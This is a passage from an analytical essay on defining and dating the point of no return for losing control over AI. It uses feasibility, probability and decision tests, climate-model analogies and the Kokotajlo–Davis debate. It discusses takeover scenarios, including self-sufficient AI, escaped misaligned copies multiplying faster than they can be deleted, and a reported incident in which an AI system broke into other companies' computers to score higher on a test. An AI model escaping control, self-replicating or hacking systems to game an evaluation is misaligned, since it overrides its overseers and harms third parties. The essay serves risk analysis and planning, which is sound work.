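The last state in the example comes from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they run on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This marker is attractive because it concerns mines and machines, which people can inspect, and doesn't require a judgement about the balance of power.

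AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would probably end themselves too, because nobody would be left to maintain the machinery they depend on. Until the systems can do that maintenance themselves, people may also be able to withhold it.

Even if AI systems still depend on human labour, withholding it might not work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still needing people for key physical tasks. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). If the systems needed 40 million workers from a population of eight billion, they would have to persuade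 or force one person in 200. If they needed 10,000, it would be one in 800,000, and hardly any strike could be complete enough to prevent that. The way back could therefore close well before AI systems become self-sufficient.

A way back could also stay open afterwards. A fully automated economy that obeys its human owners and has a working off switch meets Cotra's definition, but people still control it. Even if such an economy turned against people, they might be able to defeat it. Self-sufficiency closes a way back only if people were relying on the AI systems needing them.

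The date of the marker is uncertain. In January 2026 Cotra thought self-sufficient AI possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance of never happening. Part of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that software, which is improving fast, is their main limitation, while Lee points to clumsy hands, short working lives and the cost of repairs. Lee also doubts that AI systems would have the unwritten knowledge of the people who run chip factories. Lee thinks that if those people all disappeared, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems in that knowledge because doing so is profitable, or that the systems will work it out by trial and error.

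Even close observers may not notice when AI systems become self-sufficient. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether the systems could manage without them. Knowing what the systems can do would not settle the date either, because they might be able to build power plants long before anyone lets them. Without knowing the date, an assessor could still estimate how much a strike could achieve by tracking how many people the systems need and how many of those people would refuse to work for them.

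### Which actions count as available

The feasibility test depends on what counts as an "available" way back. If everything physically possible counts, the point of no return almost never arrives and the test is useless. Suppose a 12-digit code would shut down every hostile AI system, but nobody knows the code. Anyone with a keyboard could still type it by luck, with a chance of one in a trillion, so the way back would stay open for as long as one person could reach a keyboard.

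Philosophers have met the same problem in defining feasibility. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood gives the example of hitting the bullseye of a dartboard 100 times in a row while blindfolded. This is possible, but there is no point in deliberating about whether to do it, because even if it happened, the decision would not have settled the outcome. Chin and colleagues' definition of control also excludes the lucky guess, since it requires people to achieve their goals reliably.

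Taking "physically possible" more strictly doesn't help. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact state of every particle today allows only one future. Whether that future includes a recovery was then settled at the beginning of time, so there is no later point at which the way back closes. Greaves suggests judging chances at the level of everyday description, where a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads regardless of the exact state of its particles. A feasibility test should define its states and moves at that level too.

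Whether a way back is still open also doesn't depend on what people believe about their chances. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. Everyone else may rationally go on hoping for a revolution that can't succeed. The way back closed when the dictatorship became permanent, whether or not people ever find out.

However, people's knowledge affects what they can choose to do. If they don't know the right code, they can't choose to type it, only to guess. An assessor should therefore list the moves people could choose with the knowledge they have or could get, then judge each move's effects by the facts. A lucky guess is then listed as "type a random code", which almost always fails.

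Under the strictest version of the test, a way back is open only if it is certain to work. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines the robust viability kernel as the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system within its limits whatever happens. By that standard, we have probably already passed the point of no return for AI, because no plan for keeping control of advanced AI is guaranteed to work.

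The test should not exclude actions just because they are unlikely, since people may simply not want to do them. Southwood has heard that the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet's complete works are dull and is virtually certain never to read them, but could. Similarly, governments might be very unlikely to order a shutdown of the world's largest data centres in 2035 and still be able to do so. If an assessor excluded the shutdown because it was unlikely, governments could cite the result as proof that nothing could be done, when the only obstacle was their own reluctance.

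A better rule is to count an option as available if trying it would probably succeed, but this misses obstacles to trying. Southwood describes a concert pianist with such a pathological aversion to the tune "Chopsticks" that she can't bring herself to decide to play it, though she would easily succeed if she tried. The officials with authority to shut down an AI system could be in the same position if they had relied on its advice for so long that they could no longer decide anything against it. A shutdown would then be unavailable, even though it would work if they ordered it.

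An assessor can check each move on the list against these obstacles. A move stays on the list only if people are able to decide on it and their decision would cause the result. A general reluctance to act does not remove a move, but the assessor should record it because it matters for a forecast. The assessor also has to state whose moves the list contains, since a government can order things that a company can't.

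We still have to say how often a move must succeed. For Southwood, an action is feasible only if people would succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the cases in which they decided to do it. The philosopher Romy Jaster's account of ability, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses almost the same condition. The generous reading puts the point of no return at the moment recoverability, R(t), falls to zero, and the strict reading puts it at the moment R(t) falls below 1. Any standard between the two requires choosing a threshold for R(t), which turns the feasibility test into a probability test.

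## The probability test: how small a chance of recovery is too small?

The probability test puts the point of no return at the first time when recoverability, R(t), falls below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 10 per cent, people pass the point of no return when even their best plan has less than a 10 per cent chance of working.

The probability test uses a numerical threshold to settle cases in which recovery is possible but unlikely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because people have the same reasons to avoid it as they would if escape were impossible. But it is odd to call the loss permanent if humanity later escapes. Official definitions can leave such cases open too. *The Loss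 of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that a definition requiring "no clear path to regaining control" doesn't settle whether a very difficult and costly path counts.

To find R(t), an assessor has to compare whole plans, including what people would do after each turn of events. Suppose AI systems have seized a country's power grid. People could attack the control centres at once, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or prepare in secret for a year and then attack. The systems have an even chance of detecting the preparations. The later attack has a 10 per cent chance of success if they do and an 80 per cent chance if they don't, or 45 per cent overall. Preparing is the better plan, so R(t) is 45 per cent. The general method in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* is to start from the last decision and work backwards, choosing the best action at each step.

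### How climate researchers calculated a date

In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) asked how long the world could wait before cutting emissions and still have a high enough chance of meeting a temperature target. Their main case required a 67 per cent chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2°C, relative to the 1861–1880 average.

They also had to assume a policy. Emissions grow by 1 per cent a year until action begins. The share of energy from renewable sources, which starts at 14 per cent, then rises by two percentage points a year, so it would take 43 years to reach 100 per cent.

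Finally, Aengenheyster and colleagues fitted a stochastic model, a small set of equations with random terms, to the results of several dozen large climate models. The random terms reproduce the spread among those models. For each possible starting year, they ran the stochastic model many times and counted the runs that met the target. If these moderate cuts begin in 2035, 67 per cent of the runs stay below 2 K, compared with only 47 per cent if they begin in 2040. The point of no return for this policy is therefore 2035.

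The date changes with the policy and with the required probability:

| Policy | 50% | 67% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate cuts (share rises by 2 points a year) | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| Faster cuts (share rises by 5 points a year) | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| Immediate end to emissions | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

These dates illustrate the method. They come from a model that starts in 2015 and are not current estimates of how long the world has left.

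Raising the required probability from 50 to 95 per cent makes the date 18 years earlier under every policy. Replacing moderate cuts with an immediate end to emissions makes it 16 years later at every probability. Two people who accept the same target and the same physics could therefore give dates 34 years apart. The model's parameters matter less. When Aengenheyster and colleagues changed them one at a time by 10 per cent, the date for an immediate end to emissions moved by at most eight years, and usually by much less.

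With its random terms set to zero, the model gives 2038 as the date for moderate cuts, without showing that the date depends on a choice of probability. In the full model, cuts that begin in 2038 have a 50 to 67 per cent chance of meeting the target, so anyone who treated 2038 as a safe deadline would unknowingly accept at least a one-in-three risk of failure.

R(t) is strictly the chance under the best policy available, so an assessor has to decide which row of the table describes something people could really do. Aengenheyster and colleagues treat an immediate end to emissions as the physical limit. Even the moderate policy is ambitious. Renewables grew from almost nothing in the late 1990s to 3.6 per cent of energy use in 2017, on a narrower count than the model's, according to the economist Rick van der Ploeg, one of the paper's authors, in a press release on the science news service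 idw. The moderate policy would add more than that in two years.

The choice of threshold matters less when the chance of recovery falls quickly. Van Zalinge and colleagues calculated the point of no return for several required probabilities in two climate models. In a very simple model, raising the required probability from 80 to 99 per cent moved the date from 2127 to 2058. In a more detailed one, it moved the date only from 2057 to 2051, because the possible temperatures were so close together that the chance of success dropped from very high to very low within a few years.

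They also found that the date came about 30 years earlier when they assumed that people control emissions rather than the concentration of greenhouse gases, because the concentration keeps rising for a while after emissions start to fall. A model of AI would likewise need to distinguish what a government controls, such as an order to shut down data centres, from what it doesn't, such as the number of AI systems still running a month later.

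### The same test for a loss of control over AI

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people would have a 90 per cent chance of regaining control of AI systems if they acted at the start of 2030, and that this chance halves with every two years they wait. After *t* years it is

*R(t) = 90% × 2^(−t/2)*

R(t) falls below 50 per cent after 1.7 years, in 2031. It falls below 10 per cent after 6.3 years, in 2036, and below 1 per cent after 13.0 years, at the end of 2042. It never reaches zero, so the point of no return never comes on the generous reading of the feasibility test. On the strict reading, which requires certain success, that point had already passed in 2030.

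The wait until the point of no return is the halving time multiplied by the number of halvings it takes to get from the starting chance to the threshold:

*wait = halving time × log₂(starting chance ÷ threshold)*

Halving the threshold therefore makes the date two years later, as does overestimating the starting chance by a factor of two. A mistake about the halving time can shift the date further. If the chance halves every four years instead of every two, the waits double to 3.4, 12.7 and 26.0 years, so the error is largest for the lowest threshold. If R(t) instead fell from 90 per cent to zero in a single day, all three thresholds would give the same date.

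The date is also a poor guide to when waiting does harm. The first year of delay reduces the chance of recovery by 26 percentage points, while the year after the chance reaches 10 per cent reduces it by only three points. A government that adopted the 10 per cent threshold and acted in early 2035, more than a year before the point of no return, would have let its chance of recovery fall from 90 to 16 per cent.

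### Whose probability counts

R(t) could be an objective chance, the credence of actual experts (how likely they think recovery is), or the credence that a well-informed person would have. These can differ widely. Suppose the best plan for retaking a power grid relies on an emergency switch that nobody has tested. The way the switch is wired gives it a 5 per cent chance of working. Experts who have never seen the wiring say 40 per cent. Someone who had read the maintenance records, which are open to anyone, would say 15 per cent. With a threshold of 20 per cent, the point of no return has passed on the objective chance and the well-informed credence, but not on the experts' credence. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it has passed only on the objective chance.

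Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, so the point of no return does not move just because experts become more or less optimistic. But nobody can look up an objective probability. Expert credences are available, but the experts may lack information they could learn in a week of reading. For an estimate made in advance, the best compromise is the credence a well-informed person would have, provided the assessor states what information that person is assumed to have. Greaves considers the same choice in defining existential catastrophe and also leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

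The climate figures are closest to a well-informed credence. Aengenheyster and colleagues treated every run of the large climate models as an equally likely future. Their 67 per cent figure therefore combines randomness in the climate with scientists' uncertainty about which model is right.

For AI, uncertainty of the second kind is much larger. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites a study in which a worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI 250 times as high as a sceptical group did. If two assessors disagreed that much about R(t) in the invented example, their dates for the point of no return would be 16 years apart, whatever threshold they both used.

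Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends reporting ignorance separately, and gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. A fair guess at the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But any of the three unseen sides could have a star or be blank, so the true chance could be anything from one in six to four in six.

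An assessor could treat recovery in the same way, for example by reporting that the evidence assigns 5 per cent to recovery and 60 per cent to no recovery, and leaves 35 per cent unknown. R(t) could then be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent. If the threshold is 10 per cent, nobody yet knows whether the point of no return has passed. Lohn warns that when experts contradict one another, combining their evidence can produce figures that are no longer limits on the probability.

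### When the chance of recovery goes up again

Good news can raise an estimate of R(t) back above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and in 2036 an assessor estimates R(t) at 8 per cent and announces that the point of no return has passed. In 2038 engineers discover a fault in the AI systems' chips that lets people shut the systems down by radio, and the estimate rises to 60 per cent.

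The chips already had the fault in 2036, and engineers could have found it then if they had looked. The assessor should therefore recalculate the 2036 figure using current knowledge. If the new figure is 70 per cent, the point of no return had not passed and the announcement was a mistake. The chance of recovery still fell from 70 to 60 per cent in those two years, so people did lose some options. The published figures do not show that loss because they rise from 8 to 60 per cent.

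A lucky event, unlike new information, gives no reason to revise an earlier estimate of R(t). Suppose there was no such fault, but in 2038 a solar storm destroyed half of the AI systems' satellites and raised R(t) from 8 to 25 per cent. The figure for 2036 would still be right, because it already included the small chance of a storm. By the probability test, people would have passed the point of no return and then got a way back.

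This is a contradiction only if "no return" means that return is impossible. If R(t) is 8 per cent and people follow their best plan, they should recover in eight cases out of a hundred. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call such a recovery a second event, a large gain that offsets the earlier catastrophe but doesn't show that it never happened.

A forecaster can also separate lost options from news by asking which changes were predictable. If what people will do is fixed, including how they will respond to events, a consistent forecaster expects no change, on average, in their estimate of the chance of recovery. Anyone who expects a lower figure next year should lower their estimate now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. *The Mathematics of Modeling the Future* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which the best forecast of any future value is the present one.

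Only the average of a forecaster's possible future estimates has to equal the current estimate. A forecaster at 50 per cent can be 90 per cent sure that the estimate will fall to 46, provided there is a 10 per cent chance that it will rise to 86. *Martingale Score* (2025), which uses this property to test the reasoning of language models, also says that the direction of a change should not be predictable from the earlier belief. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) calls it a common misconception that the direction can never be predictable, and the example above supports Carlsmith.

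R(t) follows a different rule, because it is the chance of recovery under the best plan, which people may not carry out. In the power-grid example, if people prepare in secret, R(t) goes from 45 per cent to either 80 or 10, and the average is still 45. If they instead spend the year arguing while the systems strengthen their defences, the best remaining plan might have only a 30 per cent chance. R(t) would then have fallen by 15 points, and a forecaster who knew that people would argue could have predicted the drop.

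*Martingale approach to control for general jump processes* (2019) gives the general result in terms of costs. The lowest total cost that people can still achieve tends to rise while they follow a poor policy and stays the same on average if they follow the best one. The chance of recovery, R(t), therefore tends to fall under a poor policy and stays the same on average under the best one. This means that a predictable fall in R(t) measures the options people lose by not following the best plan. The steady halving in the invented example is predictable, so it can describe only people who keep putting off action. Any change beyond the predictable one comes from new information, and recalculating the earlier figure shows whether that change was due to luck or to people learning more.

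The same reasoning limits how often an announcement should prove premature. According to Carlsmith, nobody should think it more than 50 per cent likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will rise tenfold. An estimate of 8 per cent could therefore have up to an 80 per cent chance of returning to 10 per cent at some time, while an estimate of 1 per cent has at most a 10 per cent chance. This makes an estimate just below the threshold weak grounds for an announcement that is supposed to last.

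### Deriving the threshold from the costs of a mistake

One objection to the probability test is that any threshold is arbitrary. Nothing special happens when R(t) falls from 10.1 to 9.9 per cent, yet choosing a threshold of 1 per cent instead of 10 moves the date in the invented example by more than six years. The climate researchers did not derive their 67 per cent threshold from a more basic principle, and Aengenheyster and colleagues called for more scientific and political debate about the right value.

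Medicine has a method for setting a probability threshold. A doctor may have to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics for a sore throat without knowing whether the cause is a streptococcal infection. According to *How do physicians decide to treat*, there must be some probability of disease, called the threshold, at which the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea in 1975. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* describes the threshold as a trade-off between failing to treat a sick patient and treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* gives formulas in which the doctor multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and compares the totals for each choice.

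The same calculation gives a threshold for R(t) once the assessor says what people would do differently after the point of no return. Suppose a government has one team of engineers, who can either keep trying to retake the power grid or build small generators so that people can live without it. If the government gives up too early, when the attempt would have succeeded, it loses an amount *E*. If it gives up too late, after spending the engineers' time on an attempt that fails, it loses an amount *L*. It should keep trying as long as R(t) × *E* is greater than (1 − R(t)) × *L*, which means as long as R(t) is above

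*threshold = L ÷ (E + L)*

The threshold is 50 per cent if giving up too early is as bad as giving up too late, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. In the invented example, the point of no return is then 2031, 2036 or the end of 2042, respectively.

Someone still has to judge how bad each mistake would be under this reply. But people can usefully argue about whether losing self-government is nine or 99 times as bad as a wasted year of engineering, which they can't do with a bare 10 per cent. The derivation also shows why a single threshold won't serve every purpose. Only a very low chance of success could justify abandoning an attempt to regain control, while a mistaken public warning does so little harm that issuing one can be justified when the chance is still well above 50 per cent. An assessor who publishes the whole curve of R(t), as Aengenheyster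 and colleagues did for the chance of meeting their targets, lets readers apply the threshold that suits their own decisions.

When the stakes are extreme, a threshold based on the relative harm of giving up too early or too late can be too low to be useful. If giving up too early were a million times as bad as giving up too late, the threshold would be about one in a million, and the point of no return in the invented example would not come until 2069. For decades before then, people would have to keep trying even though their best plan was almost certain to fail. They would also need an assessor who could tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten million, and nobody can do that for events of this kind.

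## The decision test: can the people asking still change the outcome?

The decision test puts the point of no return at the time when a named actor's choices can no longer make a noticeable difference to the outcome. It suits someone deciding how to spend the next ten years, who needs to know whether their work could still matter. That person doesn't need to know whether the chance of recovery is one in a million or one in ten million. Kokotajlo proposed the test in 2020 for people who work on reducing the risk from AI. Their point of no return is the day they "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day could come years before the milestones that forecasters often try to date, such as the release of superhuman AI or a doubling of the world economy within four years.

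### Too late before any takeover

Kokotajlo describes three situations in which it is already too late, although no AI system holds political power. In one, a superhuman AI agent is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Only another misaligned agent could oppose the ones they release. The conquest of the world might take years, but the people working on AI risk could no longer prevent it.

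Much weaker AI systems could have the same effect by making money. They might spread through the economy and improve much faster than safety methods do. The profits would then create so much political opposition to restrictions that nobody could slow development or keep the systems out of positions of power. People working on AI risk would wish they had done more research earlier, or built a political movement when there was less opposition.

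AI might also be good at little except persuasion. Powerful factions could use it to spread their ideas, and politics could become so tribal that neither AI projects nor governments take warnings about AI seriously. Or the people giving the warnings could fall out with one another, or get worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans. They would then lose their influence because of what had happened to them, even if AI systems were no more dangerous than before.

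In each of these situations, somebody else could still prevent the disaster. The other developers could keep their agents confined, and governments could restrict AI however profitable it is. A feasibility test applied to humanity as a whole would count these options as available, because the only obstacle is the reluctance of the people who could take them. A small group that can't persuade those people has to treat their reluctance as fixed. The point of no return can therefore come years earlier for this group under the decision test than for humanity under the feasibility test.

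Kokotajlo wanted the earlier date mainly for planning careers. If AI is advancing quickly, a career plan that takes a long time to produce results may produce them too late, and "too late" has to mean after the point of no return. Kokotajlo quotes Ord making the same point about existential risks in general, that people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event.

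Planning around the point of no return instead of the takeover itself can reverse a decision. Suppose that at the start of 2027 someone can either begin work on AI safety at once or take a five-year doctorate and then get three times as much done each year. They expect a takeover at the start of 2040. If they treat that as their deadline, the doctorate looks much better, with 24 units of work against 13, where one unit is a year's work without the doctorate. If nothing they do after the start of 2034 will make a difference, the doctorate gives six units against seven. The two plans are equally good if the point of no return comes in the middle of 2034. A slow research programme or political campaign also has to produce results before the point of no return.

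In a note added to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo separates points of no return caused by AI from those with other causes. A forecast about AI should include only the first kind. But someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider nuclear war and pandemics, which could also end their influence.

### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

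Kokotajlo's definition leaves open how large a reduction in risk has to be to count as significant. An assessor can make the test exact by measuring influence, written I(t), as

*I(t) = chance of a good outcome under the actor's best choices − chance of a good outcome by default*

A good outcome here means one without an existential catastrophe. The point of no return comes when I(t) falls below a set fraction of today's influence, such as a tenth.

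The default has to be what would happen if the actor did nothing about the risk. If the default were what the actor is going to do, a government that had firmly decided on the best policy would count as having no influence, and so as past the point of no return, because its best choice and its default would be the same.

Suppose a group working on AI risk can now raise the chance of a good outcome from 40 to 60 per cent, but by 2035 can raise it by only one percentage point. This decline could happen in two very different worlds.

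| | Good outcome by default | Good outcome under the group's best choices | Influence | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 60% | 20 points | one third |
| 2035, settled badly | 2% | 3% | 1 point | about 1% |
| 2035, settled well | 97% | 98% | 1 point | one third |

In two hypothetical worlds, a group has a twentieth of the influence it has today, so by the decision test it has passed the point of no return in both. In the first, a catastrophe is almost certain, and the group's best choices give a 3 per cent chance of a good outcome. In the second, the danger has nearly gone, perhaps because engineers found a reliable way to align AI systems, so the group has little left to do and its best choices give a 98 per cent chance. Losing influence therefore doesn't always mean that a catastrophe is likely. A probability test with a threshold of 10 per cent would distinguish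 the two worlds, because only the first falls below it.

The last column shows why the unit matters. Kokotajlo's phrase "significantly reduce AI risk" could refer to the share of the risk that the group can remove. In the world that has turned out well, the group can cut the risk from 3 to 2 per cent. That is a third of the risk, the same share as today, so on that reading the group has lost none of its ability to reduce risk. Percentage points are the better unit for deciding where to work, because cutting the risk by one point adds the same amount to the chance of a good outcome whether the risk is high or low.

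Conversely, a group can be in great danger and still have a lot of influence. If the chance of a good outcome is 1 per cent by default and 15 per cent under the group's best choices, a catastrophe is likely whatever the group does. But the group still has 14 percentage points of influence, so giving up would be a serious mistake.

Like recoverability, the group's influence doesn't rise on average while people wait. Its best choices now include waiting, learning and acting later, so I(t) already includes the value of what it expects to learn. For example, people who try to make AI safe today have to prepare for systems they have never seen, and in ten years they will know more about what would help, but the expected benefit of that knowledge is already part of their influence today. A chance event can still raise influence, such as an accident that turns voters against the AI companies.

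The effect of a particular piece of work, however, can predictably rise over time. A safety project might add one point if the group carries it out in 2027 and four if the group waits until 2030, when it has the right systems to study. I(t) measures how much the group would lose by never acting, but the group needs separate figures like these to decide when to act.

### The falling ball and the net

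Zack M. Davis made the main objection to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* in the comments under the essay. Davis agreed that the time to prevent an outcome is before it happens, but thought the essay treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it is a feature of somebody's plan and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

Davis gives the example of a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose the ball falls from 44 metres, which takes three seconds, and only a net can stop it, but the net breaks if the ball's momentum is too great. After *t* seconds the momentum is 9.8 × *t* kilogram-metres per second. (Davis calls this quantity a force, but the calculation is the same.) A net that can withstand 9.8 units is useless after one second, and a net twice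 as strong is useless after two. A net that can withstand 30 units could catch the ball at any time before it lands.

Davis argued that it would be odd to use the ball's point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the strength of the net determines when that point comes. A government could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose its advisers put the point of no return at 2034, and the government rejects a plan for emergency shutdown switches because they wouldn't be ready until 2036. If the advisers assumed there would be no switches, their date doesn't show that the switches would come too late. The government should ask for two dates, one with the switches and one without.

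Kokotajlo agreed with the substance of this. The essay had defined the point of no return relative to a "we", meaning a person or group whose present influence could later shrink, and Kokotajlo thought most readers already knew that the date depended on who was asking. Davis replied that the title still compares two unlike things as though both were events. A takeover happens on a particular day that a historian could record, while the date of the point of no return depends on assumptions about what people could have done.

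Davis is right, and the objection applies equally to the feasibility and probability tests, which also depend on a list of available actions. But a date that depends on assumptions can still be useful, as a pilot's point of no return is. An assessor therefore has to publish the list of interventions with the date, and recalculate the date whenever someone proposes another intervention.

### Influence that went long ago

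Davis also doubted that any single moment would stand out, because influence over the future depends on so many causes that an identifiable point of no return would be surprising and need explaining. On this view, anyone who is pessimistic about AI and expects it to advance quickly should think that most of the loss has already happened. Some influence was lost when OpenAI launched, some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

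The essay acknowledges that influence might be lost over several years, and that this might already have begun. Davis thought the essay treated this possibility as an afterthought, and that the loss is really gradual, so a single date is at best an approximation.

Kokotajlo replied that the definition measures loss against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return comes when they lose most of what remains, so by definition it can't already have passed. Kokotajlo also offered to revise the essay and call the single date a "clarifying toy model".

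The reply works for planning. Nobody can go back and work on alignment in 1960, so influence that people lost then has no bearing on what they should do next. But the reply makes the date depend on when someone asks. Suppose a group's influence halves every two years, and the point of no return comes when it reaches a tenth of its present value. Someone who asks at the start of 2027 will get August 2033, and someone who asks at the start of 2031 will get August 2037, although nothing unexpected has happened in between. The point of no return will always be about six years and eight months away, and the group will never pass it. An assessor can avoid this by fixing the threshold, for example at a tenth of the influence the group had at the start of 2027.

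Another commenter defended the essay on practical grounds, arguing that people's influence will shrink well before an AI system kills them and that a plan that assumes otherwise won't make sense. Neither of Davis's objections applies to that claim, because it doesn't require influence to disappear on a single day or at the same time for everyone.

### Allocating effort and estimating risk

The decision test is the right one for people deciding where to put their time or money, because it measures what their choices would change. But the fraction of influence they have lost doesn't by itself tell them when to stop. A group that could once have cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and can now cut it by only one, has lost 95 per cent of its influence. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that one point would still save 80 million lives on average. The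 group should move to other work only if it could do more good there.

That comparison may depend on whether AI has turned out well or badly. Suppose a foundation can fund either the AI work in the table, which adds one percentage point to the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe in both cases, or pandemic work, which raises the chance of avoiding an existential pandemic from 90 to 92 per cent. Suppose also that the two risks are independent. If AI has turned out well, the pandemic work raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 1.9 points and the AI work by 0.9. If AI has turned out badly, the AI work still adds 0.9 points, but the pandemic work adds only 0.04, because people who escape the pandemic will almost certainly suffer the AI catastrophe. The foundation should therefore define a good outcome as one that avoids every risk it is comparing. If it looked only at its influence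 over AI, it would treat the two cases alike and make the wrong choice in one of them.

The test is a misleading way to estimate total risk, because it also counts the cases in which the problem has been solved. Ord's estimate for AI shows how large the error can be. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord gave about a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within a century. If they do, he gave an 80 per cent chance that they will come through the transition in charge of their future. The overall chance that they lose control of their future this way is therefore 10 per cent.

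Suppose this transition would settle the matter either way and leave people who work on AI risk with almost nothing to do. Under the decision test, the chance of passing the point of no return this century would then be 50 per cent, five times Ord's figure for losing control. In four out of five of those cases, these people would have lost their influence because humanity was safe. Readers will probably take a 50 per cent chance of passing a "point of no return" as a 50 per cent chance of disaster, unless the forecaster also publishes the chance that things will have gone well by then.

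## Naming the actor: companies, governments and humanity as a whole

A point of no return can pass for one actor but not another, because actors differ in what they can do. A company can delete files on its own computers, a government can order other companies to search theirs, and several governments can order searches in many countries at once.

### One escape and four dates

Suppose a company discovers 100 copies of a misaligned AI system running on computers it doesn't own. Unless somebody deletes them, their number grows by 10 per cent a day. Recovery means deleting every copy. The numbers in this example are invented.

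To get rid of the copies, an actor has to delete them faster than they multiply. When there are 200 copies, 20 new ones appear each day. An actor that can find and delete 20 a day will therefore succeed only if it starts while there are fewer than 200.

| Actor | What it can do | Deletions per day | Last day to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Cancel the system's passwords and accounts, and ask the owners of other computers to search them | 20 | Day 7 |
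| Its government | Order a search of every data centre in the country, seize computers and freeze the bank accounts that pay for the copies | 200 | Day 31 |
| A group of governments | Do all this in every member country at once, and cut network links to other countries | 2,000 | Day 55 |
| Humanity as a whole | Search everywhere, and switch off any data centre that nobody can search | 20,000 | Day 79 |

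If an executive announced on day 8 that the point of no return had passed, that would be true for the company but not for its government, which would have another 23 days. Officials who thought the announcement applied to them might give up while they could still succeed.

Humanity can delete a thousand times as many copies a day as the company can, but that extra capacity gives it only 72 more days to act. If the number of copies grew by 20 per cent a day instead of 10, the company would be too late from the start and humanity's last chance to act would come on day 37.

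The date of the company's point of no return also depends on whether the actions counted as available to it include getting help. From day 8 the company can no longer delete all the copies itself, but it can still report them to its government. If the government would respond at once, the company can still bring about a recovery until day 31. An assessor therefore has to say how other actors would respond, as well as what the named actor can do.

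A 2026 incident shows the limits of a company's authority. An OpenAI system broke into the computers of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI had the authority to do that, but not to order a search of the other companies' computers.

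### What each actor needs to stay in control

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise. Control also depends on who has it and at what level, as the sinking of the *Titanic* illustrates. The captain lost control of the ship and died. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but they kept control of what mattered more to them, reaching America alive. Similarly, a company that can't delete the escaped copies may still control all its other systems, and its government may still be able to keep the country's power stations running.

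Chin and colleagues give four requirements for being in control, including the ability to set goals and change them when they fail. On day 8 the company can no longer achieve its goal of deleting every copy, but it can adopt the goal of helping its government do so. If its managers keep trying in secret because they fear a scandal, they may use up the government's time as well as their own.

The actor also needs a working control loop, meaning that it repeatedly observes what is happening, decides what to do and acts. The company can monitor its own computers but not the ones the copies have moved to. A group of governments can observe far more and intervene in more places, but may take weeks to decide.

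The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. They point out that many small problems can overwhelm an actor that could easily handle any one of them, just as a thousand missiles can overwhelm a defence that can stop one. The company's engineers could delete any single copy, but they can't keep up with 214 copies.

Finally, the people and organisations an actor relies on must have goals that fit its own. A firm that rents out computers may not search very hard for copies of an AI, because it earns money from every copy that pays its bill. A government can fix this by fining firms that fail to search, but an AI company can only ask them to do it.

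### Why a coalition's last chance comes no earlier

If a coalition can do everything its members can, its point of no return comes no earlier than theirs. Recoverability, R(t), depends on the best available plan, and adding plans to a list can't make the best one worse. Therefore, at every time *t*,

*R(t) for the coalition ≥ R(t) for each member*

If the coalition's chance has fallen below 10 per cent, every member's chance has too. This assumes that the assessor applies the same recovery criterion and threshold to all of them, and makes the same assumptions about everyone outside the coalition.

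A coalition's point of no return often comes later than any single member's, because some plans work only if several actors carry them out together. If copies of an AI deleted in one country are replaced from another, neither country can get rid of them alone, but both might succeed by searching on the same day.

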